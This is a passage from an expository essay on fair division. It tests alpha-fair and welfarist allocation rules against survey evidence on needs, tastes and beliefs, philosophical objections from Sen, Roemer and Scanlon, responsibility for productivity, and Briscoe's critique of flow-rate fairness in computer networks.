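| Smith's vitamin per fruit | alpha = 1 | alpha = 2 | Max-min | Respondents who chose the max-min division |
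|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 12 | 9.9 | 8 | 82% of 163 |
| 20 mg | 12 | 7.4 | 4 | 82% of 146 |
| 9.1 mg | 12 | 5.6 | 2 | 38% of 52 |

At alpha = 1, individual scale invariance means that Jones gets every grapefruit, however poorly Smith absorbs the vitamin. In the first two questions, most respondents chose to equalise the men's vitamin intake.

Another 122 people answered a question about tastes. Jones and Smith are in the same tax bracket. Jones is willing to pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith is willing to pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The figures in cents match the milligrams in the first question. Another 145 people answered a question about beliefs, in which Jones and Smith disagree about how much vitamin the fruits contain and nobody knows the truth.

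| Division | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each man | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| Jones 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Jones 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| Jones 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| Jones 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Of these five options, the alpha-fair rule gives Jones 12 grapefruit if alpha is below about 1.6, nine if it is between 1.6 and 7.8, and eight if it is above 7.8. The most common answer about needs requires an alpha above 7.8, and the most common answer about tastes requires one below 1.6. Since the numbers are the same in both questions, no single alpha can produce both answers.

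The contrast is sharper when Smith's figure is 20. In the tastes version, where that figure is the most he would pay in cents, only 6 percent of 102 respondents chose the max-min division and 47 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit. When the figure was Smith's vitamin intake, 82 percent chose the max-min division.

A single alpha doesn't fit the answers about needs either. When Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, any alpha above about 4.4 selects the max-min division from the list. Only 38 percent chose it, although 82 percent of the first group gave an answer that requires an alpha above 7.8. Most people seem to have wanted to compensate Smith for his poor absorption, but many stopped when this would have left Jones with two grapefruit.

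Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that an examination may have encouraged people to look for a correct solution instead of consulting their moral views. The options also stated how much vitamin each man would get, which could have made equal amounts more attractive. But lecture audiences and economists gave similar answers.

### Building needs into the utilities

A welfarist can reply that vitamins and willingness to pay are different quantities, so the two questions only look the same. Someone who cares about health should put health into the formula. Moulin does this by giving each person a function that turns resources into a level of whatever matters. For example, a pregnant woman needs more food than an elderly man to be equally well nourished, so her function gives a lower level of nourishment for the same amount of food. Moulin adds that people are not responsible for the shape of these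 functions.

This reply works well for simple needs. If utility is vitamin intake, max-min fairness matches the majority's answer to the first two questions, and a high finite alpha comes close.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then tested whether it is enough to know that the numbers measure needs. In another question, grapefruit contain only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G, at 100 milligrams per fruit. Jones needs vitamin F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G to process each milligram of F. Smith needs only G. If Jones gets g grapefruit and half as many avocados, he can use 100g milligrams of F, and Smith gets 1,200 − 50g milligrams of G. The possible pairs of benefits are therefore the same as in the first question, and both questions are about needs.

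| Benefits to Jones and Smith | First question | Two vitamins (110 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 and 900 | 0% | 23% |
| 800 and 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 and 750 | 8% | Not offered |
| 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 38% |

The fourth option was left off the second list by mistake, but only 8 percent had chosen it in the first question, so its absence cannot explain most of the change. No value of alpha can explain why 23 percent chose 600 and 900, because 800 and 800 has both a larger total and a larger minimum.

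The benefits of 1,200 and 600 come from giving Jones all the grapefruit and each man six avocados. Avocados are the only fruit that both men can use, so some respondents may have thought it fair to split them equally. The benefits alone do not show this equal split.

The welfarist could go further and adjust the utilities until they reflect everything that people think relevant. In the first tastes question, for instance, doubling Smith's willingness to pay makes max-min fairness give Jones all 12 grapefruit, because both men then score 1,200. But the only reason to double Smith's figure is to get the desired answer. Anyone who chooses utilities this way has already judged which division is right, so the axioms can no longer help with that judgement.

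### What Sen and Roemer object to

Amartya Sen published a counterexample to welfarism in 1979. One person is hungry and has a utility of 4, while another has plenty to eat and a utility of 10. Giving the hungry person some of the other's food changes the utilities to 7 and 8. In a second scenario, no food is shared, but the hungry person is a sadist and tortures the other, which also leads to utilities of 7 and 8. Every alpha-fair rule ranks (7, 8) above (4, 10), so anyone who relies on such a rule to approve of sharing the food must also approve of the torture.

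A welfarist can avoid this by not counting sadistic pleasure, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed. The hungry person then stays at 4 while the victim falls to 8, so the torture makes things worse. However, deciding which pleasures to leave out requires a moral judgement about cruelty that the axioms don't provide.

The economist John Roemer objected to using bargaining theory to answer questions of justice in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). Nash's theorem assumes that two problems with the same possible utilities have the same solution, whatever the parties are dividing. Roemer argues in *Theories of distributive justice* that bargaining theory therefore ignores information about the available resources and people's preferences.

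*Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990), also by Roemer, shows how much Nash's result depends on this assumption. It restates his axioms for problems that specify the actual options and each party's utility from them. The axioms then hardly restrict the outcome. For example, independence still applies when some options are removed, but it no longer connects a problem about fruit to a problem about medicine that offers the same utilities.

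De Clippel (2009) recovered Nash's result by adding a condition that preferences over unavailable options do not affect the solution. Someone writing a proof can then invent extra options with whatever utilities are needed, much as Nash used the large square in his proof. Someone who thinks the kind of good matters can therefore accept Nash's restated axioms and reject the added condition.

Roemer's 1986 article also contains a theorem aimed at people who want to equalise resources instead of welfare. *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (Scanlon 1986) discusses the example behind it, in which Bob gets less utility from corn than Andrea because of their endorphin levels. If endorphins count as a hidden resource, equalising resources seems to require giving Bob more corn. Roemer's axioms extend this reasoning so far that only welfare-equalising rules satisfy them. He concludes that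 principles of justice must consider which goods are being divided.

Scanlon agrees with that conclusion but thinks one of the axioms begs the question. This axiom requires two problems to have matching solutions whenever their utility consequences match, even if the goods differ and there is no hidden resource. Scanlon sees no reason to accept this unless one already believes that utility captures everything relevant to justice.

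Scanlon gives the example of people whose religion is demanding or makes them feel guilty. If justice required equal welfare, they would be owed compensation for their beliefs. He finds this odd, since believers hold their convictions because they think them right, and do not regard them as bad luck. On his view, justice requires protection from discrimination and opportunities to practise a religion, but it is not a matter for public policy how much welfare people get from their religion.

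This approach needs a list of resources that matter. Scanlon would base it on interests, such as food, shelter and education, that people share despite their different preferences. He accepts that any list needs a justification, so people who agree to compare resources can still disagree about which ones to include.

### Several goods and absolute priority

When there are several goods, comparing resources can rule out a moderate alpha. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011) rank allocations in a way that respects people's preferences without comparing their levels of satisfaction. They find that even a minimal aversion to inequality then requires absolute priority for the worst-off.

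The result relies on three conditions. First, replacing someone's bundle of goods with another they like equally well makes an allocation neither better nor worse. Second, if two people have the same preferences and one has more of every good, transferring some of each good to the other does not make the allocation worse, provided that the giver still has more of everything. Third, the ranking of two allocations depends only on which bundles each person likes equally well as the ones they get in those allocations.

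Suppose a rich person has 30 units each of bread and milk. A poor person with the same preferences has 2 units of bread and 10 of milk, and would be equally satisfied with 10 of bread and 2 of milk.

| Step | Rich person | Poor person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (30, 30) | (2, 10) |
| Transfer one unit of each good | (29, 29) | (3, 11) |
| Swap for an equally good bundle | (29, 29) | (10.1, 2.1) |
| Transfer one unit of each good | (28, 28) | (11.1, 3.1) |
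| Swap for an equally good bundle | (28, 28) | (3.1, 11.1) |

No step makes things worse, yet overall the rich person loses 2 units of each good and the poor person gains only 1.1. The steps assume that the poor person likes (3, 11) and (10.1, 2.1) equally well. But neither bundle appears in the first or last row, so by the third condition the ranking of those two rows cannot depend on that preference. A proof can therefore use whatever intermediate preferences are needed. With enough steps of this kind, the poor person's gain can be arbitrarily small compared with the rich person's loss.

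One could avoid absolute priority by assigning people concave utility functions and adding up their utilities. Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply that constructing suitable functions is difficult and requires a lot of information. In effect, someone who wants to keep a moderate alpha has to give up the third condition and explain where the utilities come from.

Absolute priority also leaves open who counts as worst off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss one measure, the fraction of the total supply that a person would like as much as their own bundle. In the first question about Jones and Smith, this measure is equal for both when Jones has eight grapefruit and Smith has the rest, since each would be just as content with two thirds of all the fruit. If Smith absorbs 20 milligrams per fruit instead of 50, he needs more fruit but still likes both kinds equally, so any measure based only on preferences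 gives the same division as before. But 82 percent of respondents then gave Jones only four grapefruit.

### Responsibility for skills

People's claims can also depend on what they have done. Moulin retells an old story about four children who each have a claim to a flute. One has the fewest toys, one worked hard to clean and repair the flute, one is the owner's child, and one is the best player. Utilities can reflect how few toys the first child has and how much everyone would enjoy the best player's music, but not who repaired the flute or who owns it.

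Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, considers two people who divide some capital and use it to produce goods for themselves. Ann is much more productive than Bob. If this is because of talent or her parents' income, Nakamura thinks Bob should get more capital to compensate. But if they had similar talents and the same opportunities, Bob has presumably made less effort, and Nakamura thinks it would be wrong to compensate him.

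Suppose Ann would produce three units of goods with all the capital, Bob would produce one unit with all of it, and each person's output is proportional to the capital they receive. If utility is output, the alpha-fair rule divides the capital as follows.

| Rule | Ann's capital | Ann's output | Bob's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha = 0 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| alpha = 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| alpha = 2 | 37% | 1.1 | 0.63 |
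| Max-min | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Every row is the same whether Bob was lazy or has a disability. To account for responsibility, Nakamura divides each person's utility by the most that person could achieve, a measure of ability. Maximising the smaller of the resulting fractions gives Ann and Bob half the capital each. This rule is closely related to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Each rule in Nakamura's general family calculates a weighted sum of these fractions for every set of weights the planner considers plausible, and ranks outcomes by the smallest sum. The rule maximises the plain sum of the fractions if the planner considers only equal weights plausible, and the smallest fraction if the planner considers every set of weights plausible. The range of weights therefore determines how much inequality matters, as alpha does in the alpha-fair formula.

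These rules satisfy individual scale invariance, and Nakamura gives a new reason for it. If someone's effort multiplies what they can achieve, their utility in the chosen outcome should rise by the same factor. Nakamura assumes that people's utilities are comparable, so this reason differs from the usual one, which is that utilities have no common unit.

The new reason applies only if differences in talent are negligible and people have had equal opportunities, as Nakamura says. If Bob produced less because of a disability, the same rule would hold him responsible for the disability. The planner therefore has to know why Bob produces less before choosing between this rule and max-min fairness, and can't learn this from Bob's utility.

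### Flows, users and the costs they cause

Most network engineers who use alpha-fairness apply it to the rates of data flows. *Flow Rate Fairness* (Briscoe, 2007), an expired Internet standards proposal, argues that flow rate is the wrong quantity to use. Briscoe compares judging fairness by flow rate to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, no matter how many boxes each person gets.

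When ten users each have one flow on a link, every alpha above zero gives each user a tenth of the capacity. If one user instead opens ten flows, there are 19 in total and that user gets 53 percent. On the two-link network, a long-flow user who opens a second flow raises their combined rate from 1/3 to 1/2 under proportional fairness, and from 1/2 to 2/3 under max-min fairness. Raising alpha therefore does not stop users from gaining capacity by opening more flows.

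Applying the formula to users instead of flows would remove this advantage, but routers cannot identify which flows belong to the same user. Briscoe also objects that rates measure neither the benefit of sending data nor the harm to other users. The benefit per bit might be ten orders of magnitude higher for a text message than for video, and sending data slows other users down only if the network is congested.

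Briscoe measures this cost by congestion volume, the amount of a user's data that the network drops or marks because of congestion. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry 450. The line drops a tenth of the data, so in half a second the users cause congestion volumes of 10 and 15 kilobits. An internet provider could limit each customer's monthly congestion volume across all flows. Users would then decide how fast to send each flow, and Briscoe regards the relative flow rates as an outcome of fair treatment rather than a measure of it.

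His standard is that people should cover the costs they impose on others, and he concedes that such a market leaves existing inequalities in place. In *why fair sharing?*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Antonov (2007) objects that focusing on costs ignores how providers behave. Providers maximise profit, so they have an interest in favouring their most profitable customers.

A welfarist might also try to include these losses in the utilities. Suppose users A and B share a link with a capacity of 10, and A has already caused congestion that deprived others of the equivalent of 2 units. Subtracting 2 from A's utility makes A look worse off, so every alpha above zero gives A a rate of 6 and B a rate of 4. To give A less, the operator has to add 2 to A's utility instead, which gives A a rate of 4 and B a rate of 6. At alpha = 0, neither adjustment affects the choice.

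Adding 2 to A's utility works, but it overstates how well off A is. If A has a rate of 4.5 and B has 5.5, their adjusted utilities are 6.5 and 5.5. The Pigou-Dalton principle then supports a transfer from A to B, even though A has the lower rate. The transfer may well be fair because of what A did earlier, but the usual reason for the principle, that such transfers help the worse-off, no longer applies.
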